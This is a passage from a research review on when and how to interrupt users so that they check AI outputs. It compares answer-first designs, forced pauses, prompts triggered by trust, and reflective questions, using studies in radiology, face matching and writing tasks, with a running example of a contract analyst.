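Some evidence also supports forced pauses. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance (following wrong advice or rejecting right advice) and made final decisions more accurate. In the same study, showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation when trust was below 5 didn't help. This doesn't contradict the result of the meal experiment, which used a similar 30-second wait, because people with low trust are more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and making them wait for advice gives them no new reason to believe it.

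### Tests with language models

Participants in the meal experiment chose from a list of answers, so they either followed the AI or didn't. With a language model, people can accept half a paragraph, rewrite a sentence or paste the AI's text below their own. Forcing designs may therefore change how people combine the AI's text with their own but leave the errors in place.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First, in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. In eight tasks each, 34 people used a language model and a reference document to produce human-resources support dialogues. Some of the model's responses contained hallucinations, meaning statements that weren't true to the document. Forcing improved the overall quality of the text but didn't significantly reduce the harm that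 hallucinations did to it.

People often added the AI's response to a correct answer they already had, even when the two conflicted. The analyst, for example, might read the contract and type "90 days" but leave the AI's sentence about 30 days underneath, putting an error in the database. A researcher who only searched her entry for the correct figure would count it as a success, so a trial of a prompt for written work should also score the final text for contradictions.

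The study had only 34 people, so it may have missed a moderate reduction in harm from hallucinations. It gives stronger evidence that answering first can fail in a new way when the output is text. A tool might avoid this by making the user choose between the conflicting figures instead of offering a box with room for both.

Ghosh and colleagues report a more favourable result, in which a question about what an AI-written plan assumed reduced overreliance without adding to cognitive load (the mental effort of the task). However, their raw results appear to contradict their statistical model, which makes this finding hard to rely on. They also found that combining two questions might be ineffective or even harmful, so designers can't assume that adding questions will make people check more.

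*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a clearer failure. Participants judged a language model's answers to difficult questions in specialist subjects, and one group received AI-written guidelines with questions to research, which is close to what many designers would want a check prompt to do. The guidelines didn't improve performance. In the first wave of the study, people who got them answered fewer questions correctly than the control group, gave the correct answer a lower final probability, and made less progress towards it.

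The researchers offer two explanations. The questions may have divided people's attention between their own line of enquiry and someone else's, or they may have been poor questions. The analyst could face either problem. If the tool prompts her to verify the supplier's address when the mistake is in the notice period, she may spend the little time she has for careful checking on the address. A plain request to check at least lets her look where she has doubts.

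None of these studies repeats the meal experiment with a language model in place of the simulated AI. They change the task, the output and the interruption at once, so when one finds no benefit, it's hard to say which change was responsible.

### When people only slow down

Some tests measure what people do after a warning but not whether they catch errors. A pilot in *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) made ChatGPT's disclaimer about possible errors more visible. Users responded more slowly and took more actions to manage their own thinking or work. Schneider and Kharlamova interpret this as a sign of better metacognitive monitoring and control.

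That interpretation may be right, but longer response times, like longer reading times, don't prove that people caught more errors. The pilot does suggest that visibility affects behaviour.

In Welzel and Vincent's main study, 47 people did writing tasks with and without AI suggestions, and those who saw a complete AI answer tended to write text more similar to it. The researchers then built an interface that showed writers, as they worked, how closely their text matched the AI's. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing.

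High similarity to the AI's text isn't a sign of overreliance if the text is good, and in the main study the researchers had removed incorrect content from the suggestions beforehand. If the AI's summary is correct, the analyst's database should match it word for word. A meter showing that she had accepted 97% of the AI's text wouldn't show her which small part might be wrong.

### Who benefits

Need for Cognition measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues assessed it with four questions and split participants into high and low halves to see whether forcing mostly helped people who liked to think hard, which would widen the performance gap between the groups.

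| | High: explanations alone | High: forcing | Low: explanations alone | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: whole decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

The paper concludes that cognitive forcing benefited people with high Need for Cognition more. This rests mainly on results for the whole decision, where the high group's gain of nine points was statistically significant and the low group's gain of three wasn't. But that doesn't show that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference could well be due to chance. Both groups improved significantly at finding the ingredient, by 21 and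 17 points.

Surprisingly, people who enjoy hard thinking followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than the others did, with or without forcing (second row). They weren't necessarily more gullible. The others gave wrong answers other than the AI's more than twice as often, and those answers don't count as following the AI.

The low group was also worse at the task overall. With AI help, it found the right ingredient on 44% of all questions, against 67% for the high group. Some of the apparent effect of motivation may therefore be due to skill. A pause can only help people use what they already know. A new analyst who doesn't realise that "determine this agreement" means "end it" could study the clause for 30 seconds and still miss the notice period.

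Experts might gain more from an interruption for this reason, or they might gain less because they already check the right things. The meal experiment can't settle this because its participants were laypeople. Buçinca and colleagues expect the effect to generalise because experts also take mental shortcuts in serious decisions. Those shortcuts show that experts need help, but not that a forced pause provides it. Some support for interrupting experts comes from medical research they cite, in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

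Ghosh and colleagues found that people's thinking disposition and familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement, but overreliance depended mainly on which prompt they got. This is mildly reassuring for a company choosing one prompt for everyone, since it probably can't assess each employee's thinking disposition first.

The difficulty of checking may matter more than personality. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people in total and found that overreliance depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation, and payment. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier studies partly because they didn't make the AI's answer much easier to check.

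The same reasoning applies to interruptions. In the meal experiment, the picture was on the screen, so checking took only a glance. The analyst, who needs six minutes to check, still needs nearly all of that time after a ten-second pause, so the sensible response may be to wait out the pause and press accept. The same prompt could therefore fail in one tool and work in another just because the second tool links each summary to its clause.

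### What the interruption costs

A 30-second wait before each of the 100 summaries would take 50 minutes. Just to get a sense of scale, suppose it changed the analyst's decisions as much as forcing changed people's choices of ingredient. She would reject about three more of the 20 wrong summaries and about four more of the 80 correct ones. If each extra false alarm took six minutes, the waits and false alarms would take 74 minutes in total, or about 25 minutes per additional error caught.

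Checking every summary would take the full ten hours and catch up to 14 more errors than her usual skim, at about 43 minutes each. The wait would take less time per error but would leave about 11 wrong summaries in the database. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong notice period costs the company. These figures would change a great deal if she read the clause during the wait instead of looking at a progress message.

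People may also dislike being interrupted. The average ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' study give limited support for the trade-off it is often cited for, that the designs that reduce overreliance the most are the ones people like least. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than explanations alone (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly lower with forcing, but not significantly. Both groups found the task about equally difficult and preferred having the AI to working without it.

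The stronger evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task more difficult did better at spotting the right ingredient. But these correlations don't show that only unpleasant designs work. Someone who trusts the AI will follow more of its bad advice under any design, and someone who has noticed its mistakes has a good reason to like it less.

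Participants with a high Need for Cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, rated the forcing designs significantly lower for both trust and preference, while the low group's ratings didn't change significantly. The paper suggests that people who enjoy effortful thinking less might accept stricter interventions. That would be worth testing, but ratings from a 15-minute paid study are a poor guide to what people will tolerate at work, because the participants couldn't switch the prompt off and knew it would soon be over.

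Interrupting users to make them think for themselves may also leave them with fewer new ideas. *AI help me think but for myself* compares an AI that builds on the user's own reasoning with one that makes recommendations. Participants used both for investment decisions. The AI that built on their reasoning led to slightly better outcomes, and participants found it fitted better with how they thought. The recommending AI took less effort to use and gave them more new insights. New insights don't matter much when checking a notice period, but they might when using AI to find weaknesses in a contract.

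Interruptions could do harm. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A plausible reason is that people who have just completed a required check feel they have done their duty, so they look less carefully at the rest of the page.

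### Is it surprising that thinking helps?

In a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, Jessica Hullman says results like these disappoint her. Her instinct is to ask, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If so, she argues, people were probably paying little attention to begin with, and we learn more about the experiment than about how to design a good tool. She still considers the problems important and thinks the effects may be large compared with those of other remedies, but she is wary of claims that a small nudge has a big effect.

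The objection is fair to a study that shows only that interrupted people do better than people who clicked through. The meal experiment's results are less obvious. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design scored 22 points lower than those who had no AI, though the two groups should have matched if stopping to think were enough. Forcing also did not improve performance overall. The research guidelines in *Confirmation bias* failed too, which would surprise anyone who thought that any encouragement to check must help.

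Hullman also points out that the harder cases are when people do think, but start from a mistaken belief. For example, an analyst may be convinced that AI makes mistakes in legal reasoning but never in numbers. She can spend a 30-second pause carefully studying the wording of the liability clause and not check the notice period. Longer pauses won't help her much. She needs to see a few examples of wrong numbers, or get a prompt to check the notice period.

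A comment under the post, apparently also by Hullman, suggests that a simple interruption is more useful as a baseline for judging more elaborate designs, because its effect shows roughly how much people gain just by paying attention. If a company wants to know whether "Find the notice period in the contract" is a good prompt, it should compare it with both a plain pause of the same length and no prompt.

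Suppose analysts catch 30% of wrong summaries without a prompt and 40% with a plain pause. If they catch 41% with the specific prompt, its wording has added almost nothing, and the company could use the pause instead. If they catch 60%, with no more false alarms, most of the improvement comes from asking them to find the clause. Comparing the specific prompt only with no prompt would make it look useful in both cases.

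If the specific prompt is only slightly better than the pause, detecting the difference requires a large trial. With one seeded error per person, distinguishing 45% from 40% takes about 1,530 people per group, several times the total number of participants in the meal experiment.

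## When to interrupt

An interrupting prompt can come before the AI's output, while the user waits for it, after the output but before the user accepts it, when the user asks, or only when something suggests that the user trusts the AI too much. The timing affects what the user can do during the interruption. If an analyst has to pause for ten seconds before a summary appears, she has nothing to check yet. If the pause comes after the summary appears, she can look up a detail in it, such as a notice period, but she may already believe it.

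### Before the output

Designers make people answer before seeing the AI's output to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or judgement they see. An analyst who reads "30 days" in an AI summary of a contract may skim the clause for confirmation. If she has already written "90 days", the summary's figure will surprise her and give her a reason to look again.

However, people can also anchor on their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the verdicts and could change their minds. They made only 70 changes to their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI.

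| | AI shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clear-cut findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

On clear-cut findings, where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, the radiologists who answered first followed less of the AI's wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice (6% instead of 4%). Their accuracy was four percentage points higher when the AI was wrong and two points lower when it was right, so answering first would raise total accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time.

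Applied to the analyst's 20 wrong and 80 correct summaries, the same differences would mean catching 0.8 more errors and rejecting 1.6 more correct summaries. But the study had only 19 participants, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdicts didn't take longer, which surprised the researchers. One reason may be that these radiologists often spent little time on the verdicts once they saw them. They rated how much the AI sped up their work at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

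*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a more favourable result. Physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. Some got the AI's advice after their initial diagnosis, some got it together with the clinical information, and some got none. Those who got it afterwards were the most accurate, and those who got none were the least. The physicians who diagnosed before seeing the advice also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They benefited more from good advice that contradicted them, whereas the radiologists mostly ignored contradictions.

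A third trial found that it made little difference overall whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after answering. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point gap may be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap. However, physicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points.

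These studies may disagree partly because they differed in how much reasoning came with the advice. The radiologists saw only verdicts and confidence scores, which gave them little reason to reopen a diagnosis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first also got a written critique, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Professional pride may matter too. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the identity of senior experts.

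For the analyst, this suggests that a tool shouldn't just tell her that the AI disagrees with her. It should show her the clause.

The tool should also hide the analyst's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. If the analyst types "30 days" and the model receives that answer before writing its summary, a matching summary is weak evidence that she is right.

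### Only after a disagreement

A tool can also ask for the user's answer first and interrupt her only if the AI disagrees. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people, who decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Each person judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict visible from the start, and 40 where the verdict appeared only if it contradicted their first answer.

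The table converts the published percentages into mistakes per 1,000 pairs.

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person's final answer wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Total mistakes | 77 | 68 |

People did better with either kind of advice than without AI, but the two kinds didn't differ significantly in total mistakes. The paper concludes that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. But the final answers in this experiment show the reverse, since people rejected fewer correct verdicts and agreed with more wrong ones when they saw the verdicts only after a disagreement.

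The tool can't interrupt when the person and the AI make the same mistake, as they did in 19 of the 28 cases in which both ended up wrong. In the other nine, people gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

People kept their correct first answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them. They were less confident when they accepted correct advice than when they rejected incorrect advice.

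This design may suit contracts better than faces. The tool could open the notice clause, ask the analyst to type the notice period, and stop her only if her figure differs from the summary's. An error would then get through only if she and the AI misread the clause the same way. If each clause takes 20 seconds, all 100 take about 33 minutes, compared with ten hours for a full check. The method would still miss a wrong liability cap, unless the tool asked about that too.

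### While the user waits

A language model may take several seconds or more to write a long answer. A prompt during that time can help users work out what they expect to see, and it doesn't add a delay. But users may check their email instead, and those who think about the task may have nothing useful to consider.

There is little evidence about waiting on its own. The 2021 meal experiment found no significant differences between its 30-second wait and the other two forcing designs. Participants could also look at the picture of the meal while they waited, so they could start on the task.

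*Adjust for Trust* tested an "AI is thinking" message meant to make distrustful users more willing to consider the AI's advice, although the AI did no extra thinking. The message failed, but designers who want people to check AI outputs should be wary of such messages even if they work, because making the AI seem more careful would presumably make its wrong answers more convincing too.

The analyst's summaries already exist when she starts work, so any wait would be artificial. If the tool instead wrote each summary when she opened the contract, it could show her the notice clause while she waited. She might then have "90 days" in mind when the summary appeared, with almost no added delay.

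### Between the output and acceptance

A prompt can direct the user to a particular claim only after the output is on the screen. For example, a prompt shown beside a contract summary could read, "Find the notice period in the contract and confirm that it matches." At this point, the prompt should move the user's attention from whether the summary reads well to whether it is true.

If the prompt appears after the analyst clicks "accept", she has already decided and will probably see it as an obstacle to the next summary. Showing it when she finishes reading, before she can choose either button, would be better. Anchoring remains a risk, but opening the clause should reduce it because the clause states the number.

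The effect of a prompt also depends on which decision it makes harder. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding, which might prevent some careless rejections of correct advice. But if disagreement requires an explanation and agreement takes one click, people in a hurry have a reason to agree. A tool that delays only the accept button makes rejection easier and may raise the number of false alarms. The analyst should have to look at the clause before she can accept or reject the AI's answer.

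Ghosh and colleagues also asked their questions after the AI's plan appeared, but their trial's contradictory results are weak evidence for this timing. The ten-second pause in *Adjust for Trust* provides some support, although it appeared only when trust was high.

### In the middle of a task or between tasks

People who are interrupted have to remember what they were doing before they can continue. Fogliato and colleagues relate radiologists' dissatisfaction with answering before they saw the AI's verdicts to psychological research on task switching, interruption and recovery. When the verdicts appear, a radiologist who has finished a diagnosis has to stop, reassess it and reaffirm it. This is an interpretation, since the study did not measure recovery time or vary when the interruption came.

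Suppose a check prompt about the notice period appears while the analyst is comparing the liability clause with the summary. She is trying to remember two figures and her place in a long paragraph. If it takes her 30 seconds to find her place again, one interruption in each of the 100 summaries would waste 50 minutes, not counting the checks themselves. She might also skip the rest of the liability clause, thinking she has already read it.

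She has much less to keep in mind when she is between summaries. But if she has already accepted a summary, a prompt to check it comes too late to keep an error out of the database, unless the tool delays saving it. The tool could hold ten summaries and ask her to check them before it saves them, but she would then have to reopen ten contracts she considers finished. The radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests she might not change much.

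It is better to interrupt her after she has read each summary and before she decides. She then doesn't have to drop another check halfway through, and she can still correct the mistake easily. The gap between summaries is better for advice about the next contract, such as a warning that it has two notice periods.

For AI tools that take actions, a similar break comes after the AI proposes a plan and before it carries out the first step. Stopping there leaves nothing half done. If the prompt appears after six of twelve database changes, the user has to work out which changes the AI has already made.

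The case for these breaks is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about memory and on indirect evidence. A direct test would show analysts the same check prompt either while they read a clause or just after they finish the summary. It would have to count the errors they miss both in the notice period and elsewhere in the summary, because a prompt could improve one check but disrupt another.

### When the user asks

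Tools that provide help on request interrupt people less and let them start on the task without the AI. But users have to recognise when they need help, and the confidence ratings in Fernandes and colleagues' studies suggest that they often won't.

In one experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. They saw the AI's verdict at once for half of the pairs. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it, which they did for about 27% of those pairs.

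Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. But when the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for its verdict, because they often didn't ask and so missed correct advice. When they did ask, they usually followed the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. This makes sense if people ask mainly when they're unsure and so have little basis for rejecting the answer.

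The other experiment tested something closer to a request for evidence. Its 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict, but for some pairs of faces they had to ask to see a similarity score. People who asked for the score were less likely to agree with the AI. They had probably asked because they already doubted it, and the score did not remove that doubt. When the AI was right, they rejected its advice more often than when the score was visible from the start.

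People requested the score for 19.9% of wrong verdicts and 12.0% of correct ones, so their doubts were only a weak guide to where the errors were. If the analyst asked to see the contract at the same rates, she would open it for about four of the 20 wrong summaries and ten of the 80 correct ones. Even if she made no mistakes with those, she would never properly check the other 16 wrong summaries.

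A button that opens a contract clause is likely to be more useful than a similarity score, because the clause can settle the question, while the score doesn't explain why two faces match. The button should always be available, but the analyst still needs prompts to check for errors they don't suspect.

### When a signal suggests too much trust

A triggered prompt appears only when the tool detects a sign of overreliance. This spares careful users some interruptions, provided the tool can tell that they are being careful.

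*Adjust for Trust* tested this idea with a series of 30 science questions. In the condition with a forced pause, each question went as follows:

1. The participant read the question and chose one of two answers. The buttons stayed locked for the first ten seconds to encourage careful reading.
2. A simulated AI showed its answer and how confident it was.
3. If the participant had reported trust of 9 or 10 out of 10 after the previous question, the tool asked for careful consideration of the AI's advice and made the participant wait ten seconds.
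4. The participant gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI again.

The AI was correct about 71% of the time, slightly more often than people working alone (67%). Each condition had 30 participants. The pause reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate at moments of high trust.

The clearest case for using trust as a trigger comes from another part of the research, in which doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A pause that makes people more sceptical could therefore do harm when they already distrust the AI.

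The researchers also tried counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong. When users' trust was high, these reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%, depending on the task and the AI. In a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the tool showed counter-explanations when trust was high and supporting explanations when it was low. Highly trusting users accepted 42% of wrong advice, down from 56%, and distrustful users rejected 44% of correct advice, down from 65%.

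Counter-explanations worked less well when people saw them on every question. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. This supports using them selectively. But no group had to pause on every question, so the experiment can't show whether pausing only when trust was high worked better than always pausing would have.

The evidence on high-trust moments also comes from few people. The researchers repeated their main analysis after averaging each user's results and leaving out users with fewer than three relevant questions. Most conditions then had fewer than ten users left for measuring overreliance. The trends were similar, but a few people could strongly influence them.

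### Estimating trust at work

People in the experiment reported how much they trusted the AI after every question. This seems to have changed their behaviour very little, since final accuracy was 62% among people who had to report their trust and 60% among people who didn't. But a trust question after each of 100 summaries would itself be an interruption, and the analyst might soon give the same rating every time.

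The researchers therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One method used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. Another compared the AI's accuracy so far with that of the user's first answers. A third kept a running score:

new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r determines how much the latest answer matters. For example, if r is 0.2 and the old score is 0.5, a wrong answer lowers the score to 0.2. Of the other two methods, one weighted the outcomes by the AI's confidence and the other used a statistical model to predict changes in trust.

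None of the methods for estimating trust worked well. Their correlations with reported trust ranged from about 0.25 to 0.51 in new sessions, and their F1 scores for detecting high trust were all below 0.5. F1 combines the share of high-trust moments that a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. For example, a method would score 0.5 if it detected half of the high-trust moments and half of its detections were wrong.

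These scores would be even harder to use at work. The participants learned the correct answer after each question, so the tool could update its estimate immediately, but the analyst's company may not discover a wrong notice period for years.

Careless checking may be easier to detect than trust. One simple trigger is ten acceptances in a row, but the threshold needs to be chosen carefully because it would sometimes interrupt even a perfect reviewer. If 20 of 100 summaries are wrong and the errors come in random order, an analyst who accepts 90 of the 100 has about a 35% chance of accepting any given ten in a row (0.9 to the power of 10). A reviewer who rejects exactly the 20 wrong summaries still has an 11% chance.

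Accepting ten outputs in a row without opening a contract is a better sign that the analyst needs a prompt. The tool could also insert an occasional deliberate error and prompt her if she misses it. *Adjust for Trust* mentions work by Swaroop and colleagues that similarly used probe questions to identify people likely to overrely on AI. These triggers respond to what the analyst does, but they would need their own trial before a company relied on them.

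### Choosing a moment for the contract analyst

For notice periods, the most promising arrangement is for the tool to open the clause and ask the analyst for the figure before she sees the summary, then interrupt her if her figure differs from the summary's. The tool can compare numbers easily, and she doesn't need to write her own summary. If the company can't change the order, it should put the check prompt after she reads the summary and before she can accept or reject it, with the clause one click away.

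Answering first is less practical for the rest of the summary. To form an independent view of every term, she would have to read the whole contract, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. A button to open any clause can help her check terms she doubts, and a prompt after ten unopened contracts may help if she has stopped checking. The company could also reserve the stricter steps for contracts where a mistake would be expensive.

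| Moment | Benefit | Cost or likely failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the output: answer first | The user forms a view without anchoring on the AI | People may cling to their own answer and reject correct advice | Moderate, but studies disagree on overall accuracy |
| After a disagreement only | Fewer interruptions and fewer rejections of correct advice | Misses errors that the user and the AI share | One experiment on matching faces; no significant overall gain over advice shown at once |
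| While the user waits | Can use time that would otherwise be lost | The user may do something else or have nothing to check | Weak; no clear evidence for waiting on its own |
| After the output, before the decision | The user can check a specific claim | The user may have already decided, or may wait out the delay | Limited; the clearest support comes from pauses at high trust |
| Between tasks instead of mid-task | Less to remember when work resumes | May come too late to stop an error | Indirect; no direct comparison for AI checks |
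| On the user's request | Few unwanted interruptions | Users don't ask about errors they haven't noticed | Two experiments on matching faces; no overall gain |
| When trust seems too high | Targets the people most likely to accept wrong advice | Trust is hard to estimate, and false alarms annoy careful users | Promising in small experiments that asked users about their trust; untested with trust estimated at work |

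## What to ask

A vague prompt, such as "Please check this summary carefully", leaves the analyst to work out what to check. A mark beside a specific detail, such as the notice period, saves her that work but helps only if that detail is wrong.

There is less evidence on what to ask people than on whether to interrupt them at all. Several studies of reflective questions measured how people searched or how involved they felt, but didn't count the errors they caught.

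### Reminders and questions about confidence

A general reminder gives people no new information, so it can help only when they already know enough to spot the error and haven't been paying attention. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites research in which prompts about accuracy improved the quality of the news people went on to share. People can often see that a headline is implausible if they think for a moment. The analyst can't see that a notice period is wrong this way, because 30 days and 90 days are both ordinary. A reminder might help her notice that a summary puts the end of a contract before its start, but to catch the notice period she has to open the contract, which the reminder doesn't mention.

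Asking "How sure are you that this summary is correct?" would let the tool make the analyst check the summaries she doubts, which helps only if she tends to doubt the ones that contain errors. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only 62% of the time. If the analyst's confidence were equally informative, the 20 summaries she felt least sure about would include about six of the 20 wrong ones (assuming that her confidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory). Twenty summaries picked at random would include four on average. Answering 100 questions about her confidence would therefore help her find about two more errors in the same two hours of checking.

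The question might also make her look again before she answers, but that benefit would need its own trial.

### Asking what the user might have missed

Other reflection prompts ask people what surprised them, what they don't understand or what they have overlooked. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025) tested five kinds on 40 students who were researching how AI affects education. The students had up to 25 minutes with Perplexity, an AI search tool that links to its sources. Half had a plain notepad beside it. For the other half, a researcher watched their screens and sent questions that appeared in the notepad.

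The table applies each kind to the analyst's wrong notice period. The last column is inferred, because the study did not involve contracts.

| Kind of question | Example from the study | Would it expose "30 days" as wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | "Think about the qualities you want Perplexity's responses to have." | No. She already wants accurate summaries |
| Monitoring | "Did you find anything unexpected?" | Only if 30 days surprises her |
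| Comprehension | Is there anything you don't fully understand? | Probably not. "30 days' notice" is easy to understand |
| Broadening perspectives | "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" | No, but she might look for a missing term |
| Consolidation | Summarise the main points you have learned | Only if she goes back to the contract to do it |

Students who got the questions covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for those who didn't, and 80% of them pursued an idea with a follow-up query, compared with 50%. The second difference only just reached statistical significance. Six of the 20 students without questions stopped within ten minutes, four of them after a single query. Only one student with questions stopped that early.

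Students with questions also clicked on slightly more sources (3.75 against 2.75), but this could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone noticed an error in Perplexity's answers.

The interviews suggest why such questions might miss errors. One student followed the monitoring question and looked for something unexpected, but found that everything "could be reasonably assumed". A false statement that fits what people already believe would pass the same test. Another student, when asked for a summary, had Perplexity write it.

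*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hidden researcher with software that monitored people's queries, notes and clicks, and showed them a question or some encouragement every few minutes. Messages written by a language model had proved too inconsistent in earlier attempts, so the model only chose between messages written in advance. The study compared this tool with an otherwise identical one without the messages. The 146 participants researched either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music in school exams.

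The researchers measured how widely each person searched by calculating how far apart in meaning the person's queries were. On the music topic, people who saw the messages searched more broadly (0.34 against 0.28), a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. On the social media topic, which participants said they knew more about, the difference was smaller and not significant (0.26 against 0.23). The messages had no clear effect on how many sources people opened.

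Broader searching can help people find what an AI answer leaves out. If an AI summary of a contract doesn't mention renewal, an analyst who asks herself what is missing might search the contract for a renewal clause and find that it renews automatically. But she could also ask an AI ten varied questions and accept wrong answers to all of them.

People who saw the messages also felt more confident in their final opinions. Singh and colleagues suggest that engaging more deeply gave people better grounds for those opinions, but caution that confidence doesn't measure how much they learned. The tool also praised people who had opened sources, which may have reassured them even if they hadn't read the sources critically. Someone who reviews AI outputs would be worse off if they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

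### Asking what the AI assumed

Questions about the AI's reasoning direct attention to the output rather than the user's state of mind. Ghosh and colleagues cite *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025), which classifies Socratic questions. These lead people to examine the grounds for a belief without telling them what to conclude. For a contract summary, a designer might try "Which clause supports this figure?" or "What would happen if this figure were wrong?" The analyst has to open the contract to answer the first question but can answer the second without checking anything. A taxonomy helps designers find such questions, but they need a trial to choose between them.

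Ghosh and colleagues compared two questions in a trial where 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts. Both questions are based on the psychologist Diane Halpern's account of critical thinking. To answer the assumptions question, people must find and judge the premises behind a conclusion, a skill called argument analysis. To answer the what-if question, they must imagine a change to the plan and work out its consequences, which is a form of hypothesis testing.

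Each of the five writing tasks went as follows:

1. The participant saw the task and its source material, then clicked a button to get the AI's plan and a draft based on it.
2. The participant rated how ready the plan and draft were, from 1 to 5.
3. The participant answered the assumptions question, the what-if question or both, or just pressed "Proceed".
4. The participant rated readiness again and wrote feedback on what needed fixing.

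In one task, participants had to report what users thought of a productivity app. The planted error was a step in the AI's plan that called for emphasising the positives. So the draft described "a largely positive user experience", although many reviewers had complained about vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing. To catch this, participants had to compare the draft with nearly 1,000 words of reviews.

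For the assumptions question, participants chose at least one step of the plan and picked the assumptions behind it from a list, or wrote their own. For the what-if question, they chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.

| Measure | Highest | Lowest | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (accepting flawed work) | What-if | Assumptions | Assumptions below what-if (V = 0.19) |
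| Underreliance (rejecting sound work) | No question | Assumptions | None |
| Accurate feedback, all tasks | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions above what-if (V = 0.12) |
| Changed the first readiness rating | Assumptions | No question | Assumptions above no question (V = 0.12) and above what-if (V = 0.12) |

V is Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). With two groups of similar size, a V of 0.19 means they differ by at most about 19 percentage points, and a V of 0.12 means they differ by at most about 12.

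The paper emphasises that the assumptions group had the lowest overreliance, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the what-if group. The difference from people who got no question could be due to chance. These results therefore give a company less reason to add the assumptions question to a tool without prompts than the paper's summary suggests.

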